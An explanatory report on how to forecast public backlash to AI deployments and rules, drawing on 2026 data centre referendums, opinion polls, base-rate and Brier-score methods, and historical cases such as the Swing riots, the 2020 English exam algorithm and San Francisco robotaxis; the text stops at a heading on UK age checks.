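# Forecasting public backlash to AI deployments and AI rules

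## What backlash is and what a forecast of it must state

Public backlash to artificial intelligence (AI) is organised or electoral resistance meant to stop or reverse a decision about AI, or to punish those who made it. The decision may be a government rule or a deployment, which puts an AI system or its infrastructure into use where people encounter it. Forecasting backlash means estimating the probability of such resistance while there is still time to change the plan.

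In February 2026 the council of Wilmington, a small city in Ohio, voted five to two to rezone 500 acres for a data centre, a warehouse of computers of the kind used to train and run AI models. WHIO, a local television station, reported that opponents were already planning a referendum that night. They needed 1,122 valid signatures and filed 1,529 on 20 March, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. In November roughly 80% of voters rejected the rezoning, according to the Van Wert Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

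### Backlash, dislike and lobbying

Political scientists have a stricter definition than the one above. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn (2020) say that backlash must seek a return to a prior social condition (a "retrograde objective"), have extraordinary goals and tactics that challenge the usual scripts of politics, and enter mainstream public discourse. Wilmington's residents did want the old zoning back, and their dispute reached the regional news. But they probably did nothing extraordinary, since referendums are routine in Ohio.

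The word "extraordinary" is hard to use in a forecast because two careful judges could disagree about whether the same petition qualifies, and nobody can score a forecast that depends on their verdict. The working definition here therefore keeps the aim of undoing or punishing a decision, states the threshold as a number, and drops the requirement for unusual tactics. This definition includes a good deal of ordinary politics, whereas Alter and Zürn (2020), in *Theorising backlash politics*, hold that backlash is a distinct kind of contention. Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy backlash*, argue that resistance to climate policy can be ordinary and extraordinary politics at once, and they caution against taming the concept. That seems right as a description of climate politics, but a forecast still has to predict something countable.

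Dislike of AI is much more common than backlash against it. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and published the results in June. It found that 49% use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Only 16% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be positive, while 40% expected it to be negative, 31% expected equal parts good and bad, and 13% were not sure. Asked about the pace of AI, 63% called it too quick and 2% too slow. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are also more likely to expect harm from it.

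Many Americans use AI and are pessimistic about its direction, but that combination predicts little by itself. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot may also sign a petition against a data centre, or may only complain to a pollster. A company also can't use a national percentage to predict which of two towns in the same state will force a vote.

Non-use is different again. Among adults who do not use chatbots, 60% told Pew Research Center that lack of interest was a major reason, and 54% cited worries about their personal information. The developer loses these people as customers, but they do not block anyone else's use of the product, and most are not trying to.

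Lobbying by firms differs from backlash, which comes from the public. A company can use money and professional staff to press for or against a rule even if the public takes no interest. Such efforts can also fail to sway the public. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI super PACs (committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates) struggled to turn their spending into wins in those elections. The distinction is less clear when a company pays for a petition drive. A workable test is whether the effort depends on signatures, votes or protest from people who have no stake in the company.

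### From opinion to resistance

Opinion becomes resistance in five steps. People notice a change, blame someone for it, organise, find a venue and impose consequences on whoever they blame. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A project that almost everyone dislikes can still have decent odds of going ahead, because any of the steps can fail.

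People notice an AI deployment more easily when it is a building than when it is software. Angela Huffman, a farmer who helped organise against a data centre in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, read about the plan in her newspaper, and she told the Van Wert Independent that the people she approached for signatures "already knew about the issue". In the Pew survey, by contrast, 10% of adults could not say whether they ever read AI summaries in search results. Someone whose benefit claim goes through an automated system may never learn that it did, in which case they cannot object to its use.

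Blame needs a target, and people can be angry about AI for years without one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was slipping out of their control (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). A council vote gives that anger named targets and a date. Splitting responsibility between companies did not prevent a backlash in Upper Sandusky. Smartland Energy, which proposed a gas plant to power the site, stressed that it would not build, own or run the data centre, but nearly 77% of voters still chose to ban data centres from the city.

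Many efforts fail at the organising stage. In Van Wert, also in Ohio, opponents of a $10 billion data centre needed 323 valid signatures and got 255, according to the Van Wert Independent's *data center initiative falls short* (2026). In Joplin, Missouri, opponents had about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. A statewide ban in Ohio needed more than 413,000 valid signatures from half of the state's 88 counties, and an all-volunteer group had about three months to collect them, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). The group missed the 2026 ballot and now aims for 2027, according to Henry's *Data center ban won't be on fall ballot* (2026).

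Intensity, or how strongly a person holds a view, matters most at this step. In the Pew figures, people who expect a negative effect on society outnumber those who expect a positive one by 2.5 to 1. Among those who answered "very negative" or "very positive", the ratio is 5 to 1 (20% to 4%). Wilmington's petition needed only about 1,100 signers, which a determined minority can supply whatever the majority thinks.

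A venue is a place where opponents can block or reverse a decision, such as a zoning board, a court, a legislature or a ballot. Whether one exists depends mostly on the law, so this is the easiest step to check in advance. Ohio's constitution lets voters overturn legislative acts but not administrative ones, as Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* explains. The village of Ashville tried to prevent a referendum on a data centre resolution by declaring it an emergency. The state's Supreme Court found that the village had given no specific reason for the urgency and ordered it to send the petition to the elections board. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data centre were not open to referendum. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal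 descriptions of the land.

Finally, a forecast must state what consequences the backlash will have for the side it opposes. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one. In Augusta Township, Michigan, about 90% of voters overturned a rezoning, and residents filed petitions to recall all seven members of the township board, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). But a win at the polls can also have very little effect on the other side. Nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, said no to data centres, but the referendum was only advisory (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*), so the council could still approve them.

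### When salience matters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people, compared with other issues, when they vote or act. AI competes with issues that many people rank first. When Gallup asked Americans in February 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 29% named government, 20% immigration and 11% the economy, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026).

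Two measures of how much AI mattered to voters in the November elections differ widely, most likely because the questions took different forms. According to Mills, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a webinar that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Miller cites a nationwide poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. Buchanan's figure looks like the share who picked AI from a list of competing issues, whereas the other poll seems to have let voters rate AI without choosing it over other issues. If so, the results are consistent, since many voters could call AI a major factor while few put it first.

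Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests, by Ballotpedia's count, which Mills cites, even though the issue had low salience. A ballot measure puts a single issue to voters, and those who care far more about grocery prices still have an opinion on it. In elections for office, AI competes with every other issue. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but their voters may have had many other reasons. So a forecaster should weigh salience heavily for a candidate race and lightly for a referendum that has already qualified.

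### What people are resisting

A forecast should also specify which kind of decision it concerns, because the likely opponents differ. A deployment mobilises the people who live or work near it. A rule that restricts AI takes something from people who sell or use the product. Half of adults use chatbots, so that group could be large if the rule affects the chatbots they use. A decision that loosens rules, such as a national law that overrides stricter state laws, provokes people who want to keep their existing protections. These categories often overlap in local land use. For example, Wilmington's rezoning loosened a rule to permit a deployment.

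Confusing these kinds leads to misreadings of the evidence. The one contest that the data centre industry "won" in November was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have imposed tighter reviews on large future projects. The measure would not have affected the data centre already under way (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Voters rejected a restrictive rule, which does not show whether they like data centres, and the mayor, who had opposed the measure, objected to reading the result as support for them.

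The reaction to an AI rule also depends on who writes it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Between August 2024 and February 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Some of the resistance to any AI rule will probably depend on which party holds the presidency, whatever the rule contains.

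### Writing a forecast that someone can check

A checkable forecast states an actor, an action, a venue, a threshold, a date and a source of resolution, which is the record used to decide whether the event happened. Leaving any of these vague makes later disagreement about the outcome more likely, and the disputes of 2026 provide examples.

A forecast that a petition will get enough signatures must state whose count will decide. The charter of Trenton, Ohio, lets 10% of the city's "electors" put an amendment on the ballot, and WYSU's *Why did Trenton Council reject a ballot petition to ban data centers?* (2026) describes a council meeting whose outcome depended on the meaning of that word. If electors are registered voters, of whom Trenton had 8,197, the petition needed 820 signatures. If they are the 1,277 people who voted in the last municipal election, it needed 128. The residents had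 336. The state's Supreme Court ordered a vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. Without that detail about whose count would decide, a forecaster could not have known for weeks whether the forecast had come true.

A forecast must define the action just as carefully. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned for a vote on a data centre ordinance they thought too weak, and the council repealed the ordinance before anyone could vote. The question "Will voters overturn the ordinance?" therefore resolves as no, while "Will the ordinance cease to be in force?" resolves as yes, though the mayor said the council could re-enact it at its next meeting.

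A forecast must also name its source, because tallies of the November measures disagree. Ballotpedia counted 41 contests and 40 defeats for development. Data Centers on the Ballot, a site cited by the Van Wert Independent, counted 47 measures and 44 defeats, with two results outstanding. A forecast of "at least 42 defeats" would be correct only by the second count.

Now consider a question that people do ask: will people revolt against robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry paying passengers? Nobody could score that. These three could be scored:

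1. Will voters in at least one US city or county approve a binding ballot measure that bans or caps robotaxis between 1 January and 31 December 2027, according to Ballotpedia?
2. Will at least one US state legislature enact a law by 31 December 2027 that requires a human driver aboard every robotaxi, according to that state's official record of new laws?
3. Will protest or vandalism on the streets lead Waymo, a robotaxi company, to halt paid rides throughout any US city for at least seven days in a row during 2027, according to a statement by the company that gives this as a reason?

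The probabilities that voters, legislators or a company facing street protests will act could differ widely. If a state forbids its cities to regulate robotaxis, opponents cannot use city ballot measures and may turn to the legislature. Narrow questions can miss resistance that takes a form nobody wrote down. Asking several questions covers more of these forms but takes more work.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

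The usual starting point for a probability is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. Deciding which cases are comparable is difficult. Opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 contests (98%) in Ballotpedia's count. That figure is the wrong base rate for a company choosing a site, because it covers only disputes that reached a ballot and so leaves out Van Wert, Joplin and Independence. It becomes relevant once a petition has qualified. Until then, the company needs the share of all announced sites where opponents qualified a petition.

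Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events an 80% chance, about forty should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

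Suppose ten towns have petition drives and five of the drives reach the ballot. Three forecasters estimated each drive's probability of success beforehand. One gave every drive 50%. The other two rated the same five drives as likely to succeed and the other five as unlikely. Four of the likely drives succeeded, and so did one of the unlikely ones.

| Stated probabilities | Working | Brier score |
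|---|---|---|
| 50% for all ten towns | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, divided by 10 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five towns, 20% for five | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, divided by 10 | 0.16 |
| 95% for five towns, 5% for five | 8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025 = 1.825, divided by 10 | 0.18 |

The forecaster who said 50% for every town was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts couldn't help anyone choose between towns. The forecaster who said 80% for some towns and 20% for others was equally well calibrated and also distinguished towns where backlash was more likely from those where it was less likely. The third forecaster distinguished them just as well but was overconfident, and two confident misses cancelled part of the gain from telling the towns apart.

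A forecast's score is informative only when compared with the score from predicting the base rate on the same questions. Someone who gave opponents a 98% chance in each of the 41 November contests would have scored about 0.02, which is excellent, without knowing anything about the towns.

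## Base rates from past resistance to machines and automated systems

Ballotpedia could count the data centre contests of November 2026 because election officials publish every ballot. Nobody keeps an equivalent list of the machines and automated systems that people might have resisted. The surviving records are mostly of conflicts, so a forecaster can easily find cases of backlash but not the total number of comparable cases needed to calculate a base rate.

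### Choosing comparison cases

Surviving records miss many of the threshing machines used in early nineteenth-century England. Farm workers attacked 514 of these machines, which separated grain from its husks, in the second half of 1830. For *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched old newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. They found them for only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters had attacked the machines. In most of the other parishes, the machine is probably known today only because somebody broke it. A historian who relied on reports of attacks would therefore conclude that nearly every threshing machine was attacked.

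A news search can overstate how often automated systems provoke a backlash, because journalists are more likely to report the deployments that people resist. Suppose that firms and governments deploy 1,000 automated systems and 30 of them meet organised resistance. Journalists report all 30, along with 20 of the 970 that nobody fought. Someone who searches the archive will find 50 cases and conclude that 60% of deployments provoke a backlash, when the true rate is 3%.

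A forecaster should pick cases by features that were visible before the outcome, and only then look up what happened. A register of planning applications is a better starting point than a newspaper archive because it includes cases that drew little attention. The forecaster must also decide how similar the cases have to be. Large data centres proposed in rural Ohio since 2025 closely resemble the next such proposal, but there are few of them. A list of all labour-saving machines since 1800 would be much longer, but most of it would be of doubtful relevance to that proposal. It is usually worth working out the base rate for both the narrow and the broad set of cases. If the two rates are far apart, the forecast should be less confident.

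The historical cases below are useful for seeing what set off the resistance, who organised it, which venue they used, and how much of this a forecaster could have known in advance. They can't supply a base rate because most of them are famous.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Before mechanisation, threshing by hand provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. By 1830 the machines had spread unevenly, and winter unemployment was 7.6% where farmers had adopted them and 5.5% elsewhere.

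The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Rural workers and local craftsmen had no official way to block a machine, and they turned to arson, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities, in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The army put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

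Caprettini and Voth compared 9,674 parishes and found that the probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded threshing machine, about twice the 13.6% in the rest. Still, about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had none on record. Many of those surely had a machine that the newspapers never mentioned, and such omissions tend to make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was.

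Farmers might have installed machines in places that were already restless, or avoided such places, so the study used soil type to isolate the machines' effect. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and heavy clay made English wheat harder to grow. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines, and about half as many riots, as parishes with no heavy soil. Heavy soil had no clear relation to unrest before the machines spread. This is good evidence that the machines caused riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison gives 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine, while the soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6. The second estimate is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. It is probably so high because each recorded machine represents several unrecorded ones.

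The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town as in the more distant half, presumably because labourers there could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive because their soil method was too weak to use on half of the sample.

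A careful observer in 1829 could have known about the soil, the enclosures and the distance to the nearest factory town, but the year of the riots was much harder to foresee. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the riots to a wildfire. He said "Someone's always going to throw a match", and that the question is why the forest was dry. The evidence helps forecasters rank places by risk but is little help in predicting when unrest will start.

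It is less clear whether the rioters got what they wanted. A working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article's abstract omits this finding, so a forecaster should give it little weight.

### Industrial robots and votes in Europe

Resistance to automation can also show up in how people vote, even when nobody mentions machines. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Automation may already have pushed some people out of the jobs it threatened, so instead of using people's current jobs, they estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the labour market before robots were adopted. They combined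 these estimates with how easily machines can do each occupation and how fast the person's country was adopting robots.

People at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to a summary by Bocconi University, where the researchers work. That gap is large compared with average support for such parties, which was around 5% in the sample. In the north of France in 2002, where exposure was especially unequal, the gap between the most and least exposed reached 6.5 points.

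This case has no single trigger, because robots arrived over many years. Parties did the organising, and people reacted by voting in a national election. They supported parties whose programmes were mostly about other things, and the robots stayed in use. It is doubtful whether this counts as backlash against a deployment under the definition used here, since the voters were not trying to stop one. The people more exposed to robots also reported worse economic conditions and less satisfaction with government, and they were less likely to have a permanent contract. They may have been voting in response to any of these. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he suspects the reaction took a right-wing form partly because trade unions had declined.

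A forecaster could have known most of the exposure measure beforehand, because it is based on the earlier labour market and the content of jobs, but would still have had to guess how fast each country would buy robots. Even in the most exposed groups, the great majority voted for somebody else. The study supports a forecast that automation will shift some votes over a decade, but it doesn't help a firm predict whether people will resist the robots in a particular factory.

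### The exam-grading algorithm of 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. In England the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to assign grades for A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject, and the model fitted the ranking to the school's results in earlier years. The model was fairly simple and used no machine learning, but it automatically made consequential decisions about individuals.

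The release of results on 13 August triggered the backlash. Nearly 40% of grades were lower than the ones teachers had proposed. Students protested outside the Department for Education, parents and teachers complained to their members of parliament, and campaigners prepared legal challenges. On 17 August, the government abandoned the model and let teachers' grades stand wherever they were higher.

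Average results had not fallen, and the share of top grades was higher than in 2019. Students objected because their own grades were lower than their teachers had thought they deserved, and many lost a university place as a result. The model also relied more on teachers' judgement for very small classes, which favoured private schools.

Almost all of this was foreseeable. Ofqual had run the model, so it could count the downgrades before anyone else saw them, and several hundred thousand people would open their results on a fixed date. Scotland's exam authority had also published moderated grades on 4 August, students had protested, and the Scottish government had reversed the downgrades a week later. That one case was similar enough that, by 12 August, a forecaster should have put a high probability on a reversal in England.

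### Robotaxis in San Francisco and elsewhere

Two state agencies license robotaxis in California, and cities cannot veto their decisions. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire and transport officials had complained for months about driverless cars that blocked emergency vehicles and traffic, and activists had disabled cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets.

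Opponents lost that decision, but one of the companies, Cruise, was off the road within three months. In October a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing public safety and the company's failure to give it the full facts. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded, although a crowd burned one of its cars in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024.

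Cruise lost its permits mainly because of a crash and the company's handling of it, so a forecast based on local opposition alone would have missed the suspension. A forecaster could have known from the fire department's reports that the cars were causing trouble, and from state law that the city could not stop them. Nobody could have predicted the date of the crash, but it was reasonable to expect a serious accident eventually.

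Elsewhere, the dispute over driverless cars has moved to whichever government body can block them. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, with support from the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing robotaxi services outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. A 2017 Texas law barred cities from regulating driverless cars, so opponents in Austin had no city permit to contest when Waymo launched there in 2025. The difference in law is enough to explain much of the difference in outcome between Boston and Austin, though local opinion of the cars may differ too.

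### Automation that met little resistance

In the late 1910s, the American company AT&T began to replace telephone operators, who connected calls by hand, with mechanical switching. It converted its exchanges city by city over several decades, and high turnover among operators let it cut many jobs by not refilling them. Operators went on strike in this period over pay and conditions, among other things, but mechanical switching provoked nothing like the Swing riots. Office software later took over much of secretaries' typing and filing, also without organised resistance on a comparable scale.

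Caprettini and Voth contrast these two occupations with threshing. Both changes were gradual and affected a small part of the labour force, whereas threshing was the main source of income for many months of the year for farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most English counties. They also note that manual threshers got no new skilled jobs in return, while more recent technologies have often created some. Their account is plausible, but gradual change also makes resistance harder to see, because newspapers have no event to report when people leave an occupation one at a time.

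### A base rate for US data centres

Data centres come closest to having a usable base rate, because several organisations count proposals as well as conflicts. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* reports a review by Heatmap Pro, the data service of an energy news site. Heatmap Pro found at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023. At least 99 of the 770 planned projects it counted were contested.

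About 13% of planned projects were contested, and 25% of those were cancelled, so the cancellation rate for all planned projects is about 3%. The 3% rate suits a newly announced site, and the 25% rate suits one that already faces packed public hearings.

Other lists of proposals give other rates. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, reported more than 1,000 pending proposals. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* reports 3,146 projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. Many of those presumably haven't reached a zoning board yet, so residents have had nothing to oppose.

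The base rate also depends on how the event is defined. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers, found in its *Q2 2025 UPDATE* that 66% of the protested projects it followed that quarter were "blocked or delayed". That figure counts a three-month delay the same as a permanent defeat.

| Event | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation in 2025 (25 projects) | 3,146 projects due to start in 2026–2030 (Industrial Info Resources) | 0.8% |
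| Cancellation in 2025 (25 projects) | 770 planned projects (Gizmodo) | 3.2% |
| Cancellation in 2025 (25 projects) | 99 contested projects (Gizmodo) | 25% |
| Eventual cancellation, estimate of January 2026 | Projects under sustained opposition (Gizmodo) | about 40% |
| Block or delay, second quarter of 2025 | Protested projects under tracking (Data Center Watch) | 66% |

The base rate varies by a factor of about 80 depending on the row chosen. Sampling error is small in comparison. For 25 cases out of 99, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 34%.

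#### Pending projects

The 25% figure is also biased, because it counts all 74 contested projects that had not been cancelled as survivors, when many were still waiting for a decision. If, for example, 40 of them had final approval and 34 were pending, the eventual cancellation rate would be between 25%, if all 34 went ahead, and 60%, if all 34 failed.

Leaving out the pending projects gives 25 out of 65, or 38%, which is probably too high. A council can reject a project at its first hearing, while a successful project needs permits and may face lawsuits before it counts as safe, so failures are recorded sooner. A better method is to measure what share of the projects announced in the same half-year had failed 24 months later. That takes two years, and the rate has been changing faster than that, since 21 of the 25 cancellations in 2025 came in the second half of the year.

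#### The newest counts

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), published on 6 October, reports at least $260 billion of cancelled investment so far that year, half of it in the third quarter. About half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, up from 40% in the January review, although the two groups of projects may not match exactly. Heatmap also estimates that about $1 trillion of investment faces sustained or meaningful opposition. Cancelled projects are therefore a much smaller share by value than by number, perhaps because many of the largest disputes were still unresolved.

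The article doesn't say how many projects were cancelled. The most recent count comes from Relae, a climate consultancy with its own tracker. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae valued those projects at $64 billion. That is half of Heatmap's figure for the same quarter. A base rate should use the number of projects rather than their dollar value, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment and one very large campus can change a quarterly total by billions.

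A broader measure, by contrast, fell between the first two quarters of the year. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects in the first quarter, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 for the second quarter from the same tracker. Quarterly numbers are noisy, so two are too few to project a trend. But the rise in cancellations since 2024 is too large to be noise. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) says the rise bears out a prediction its analysts made in late 2024, when the annual count was six.

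Part of the rise in cancellations reflects more proposals. Heatmap's researchers argued that cancellations had outpaced the industry's growth, because the number of cancellations quadrupled while data centres' electricity use grew by about 22%. That comparison is weak because electricity use measures the centres already running, and the number of proposals may have grown much faster. The fair test would be cancellations per proposal each year.

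#### Local restrictions

A project can also fail because the local government changes the rules. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* recorded more than 60 towns, cities and counties with a moratorium or a restrictive ordinance early in 2026. That is less than 0.2% of the nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States, but the rate is almost useless because no developer has shown interest in most of them.

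Counting only places with a proposal, the obvious correction, leaves out some restrictions. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025 although developers had shown almost no interest in the county. A count of cancelled projects also misses this kind of resistance, because there is no project to cancel. Other restrictions come from bodies that a developer might not think to watch. In April 2026 the utilities authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted new water and sewer services for data centres for a year, as Mural describes.

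### Whether opposition caused the cancellations

Local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 stopped projects, and zoning bans stopped another four. A public body made the decision in those 11 cases, so the link to opposition is fairly direct. Developers withdrew the other five. Some may have expected to lose, but a developer can also withdraw because it cannot get power or finance, and it may blame local opposition because that is less embarrassing to admit.

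Clark and Halsey (2026) argue in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that connecting to the electricity grid is a bigger obstacle for large operators than local approval. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of the projects then under way to be completed. If he is roughly right, many contested projects would have failed without any opposition. The effect of opposition is the difference between the failure rates of contested and uncontested projects, which can't be calculated from a tracker that covers only contested ones.

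Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, found similar problems in an early report by Data Center Watch. Permitting processes or changes in regulation had caused many of the delays. Several large projects listed as blocked or cancelled had met no local opposition, and the companies behind them had withdrawn their applications and filed similar ones nearby. Counting by project would record each of these as a defeat, even though the data centre had only moved.

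Formal denials can also be temporary. Developers sued Saline Township in Michigan to overturn its zoning decision, and construction of a $16 billion data centre there was under way by June 2026. Cancellation counts can also be too low, because trackers cannot count sites that a company quietly dropped from its shortlist after meeting hostility in another town. The 2025 figure of 3% of planned projects is a defensible starting point for cancellation after opposition, but a forecast for 2027 should start higher, perhaps at 5% to 10%. That range is a judgement, based on the assumption that about 13% to 20% of projects are contested and 40% to 50% of those fail.

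### What separates contested cases from quiet ones

In the contested cases, many people usually suffered a loss at about the same time and could see its cause. Students in England all received their grades on the same morning, and threshing machines took winter work away from whole villages. Jobs for telephone operators and secretaries declined gradually, and many of those affected would have been hired later and never knew it. The robot study fits this pattern less well, because exposure was also gradual but still affected how people voted, though not in a way that threatened robot manufacturers.

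Having alternatives also mattered. Labourers near factory towns rioted less, while a student who had lost a university place had nowhere else to go that week. Having a body that could reverse the decision quickly mattered too. A minister could restore the teachers' grades with an announcement, but San Francisco's officials could only petition a state commission.

General dislike of data centres is a poor predictor of which places will resist them. Clark and Halsey surveyed 2,247 registered voters in December 2025 and found that more than 60% opposed a large data centre in their area, with little difference between regions. Yet Texas, one of the fastest-growing markets, had no cancellations in 2025. Party loyalty is also a poor predictor. Heatmap's *Trump Country Turns on Data Centers* counts 129 opposed projects in Republican-voting areas and 93 in Democratic ones. Residents of Howell Township,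 a rural and conservative area in Michigan, got a developer to withdraw, while opponents in similar counties in Texas, West Virginia and Georgia failed.

Texas also shows that classifying a state as having "little resistance" can become outdated within a few months. Officials in Hood County rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to intervene, which suggests that residents had few venues for opposition at the time. By October 2026, however, Heatmap listed Texas among the places where a state-level moratorium had stalled projects.

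These cases support only weak inferences. Excluding data centres, four cases involved some form of resistance and two did not, and it is easy to find features that separate so few cases perfectly. If a feature were irrelevant and had an independent 50% chance of being present in each case, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of separating the four from the two, in one direction or the other. Someone who tried 20 such features would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that did. The features above have some independent support, since the parish data show the effect of alternatives across thousands of places. But without evidence from the town itself, they justify only a modest move away from the base rate, such as from 5% to 15% for a site where the loss is visible and a referendum is available, and not a forecast of 60%.

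## Base rates from past resistance to technology rules

Rules provoke resistance differently from deployments because they impose a burden or loss on everyone in a category, such as drivers, homeowners or website visitors, wherever they live. These people have to find one another before they can organise, and they usually have to persuade a national government, which is harder than persuading a town council. But a rule often takes effect for all of them on the same date, which is public in advance.

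### A checklist for countermobilisation

Policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people value, according to *Countermobilization* (Patashnik, 2023), a political scientist's study of American policy. Patashnik said in a later interview that backlash becomes forceful when motives, means and opportunities come together (Trending Globally, *How backlash came to define American politics*, 2024).

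His main example is the Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health insurance law. People had a motive to resist because the law penalised those without insurance and led insurers to cancel some existing plans. Doctors, hospitals and older patients already had organisations, which gave them the means. The opportunity came from the Republican Party, which opposed the whole law and gained more than 60 seats in the House of Representatives that year. Republicans later removed some of the most disliked provisions but failed to repeal the law.

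A forecaster can turn the three conditions into questions to answer before the decision:

1. Who will lose something, and will they notice the loss, for instance on a bill?
2. Do they think the benefits will go to people who don't deserve them?
3. Does the rule threaten something they are attached to, such as their privacy or control of their own home?
4. Do they already have organisations, money and people who know how politics works?
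5. Would a political party or another powerful group gain by taking their side?
6. Can a legislature, court or minister still change the rule, and how soon?

A "yes" to any of the first three questions can mean people have a motive. The fourth question is about means, and the last two are about opportunity. Backlash needs motive, means and opportunity, so a clear "no" on means or opportunity should lower a forecast a good deal, however angry people are.

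Patashnik contrasts two attempts to deal with climate change. Obama's cap-and-trade bill would have made companies buy permits to pollute, and voters feared higher electricity prices. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy instead. Its opponents had the same means and opportunities, but the public had much less of a motive, and no strong backlash had followed by January 2024. Congress still cut back many of those subsidies in July 2025, although no mass movement had demanded it. The checklist is for predicting resistance, so it may not predict whether a rule will last.

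The evidence behind the checklist has the same weakness as the newspaper records of threshing machines. Patashnik's database consists of about 2,000 *New York Times* articles on backlash since the 1960s, so it can't show how many policies provoked none. His case studies do include some that met little resistance, such as the bailout of American savings and loan banks. SoRelle (2025) praises the case studies in a review also titled *Countermobilization*, but objects that the definition of backlash includes ordinary politics. She suggests reserving the word for reactions to a loss of status. That definition would be tidier, but a loss of status is much harder to observe in advance than a higher fuel bill.

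### Age checks in the United Kingdom

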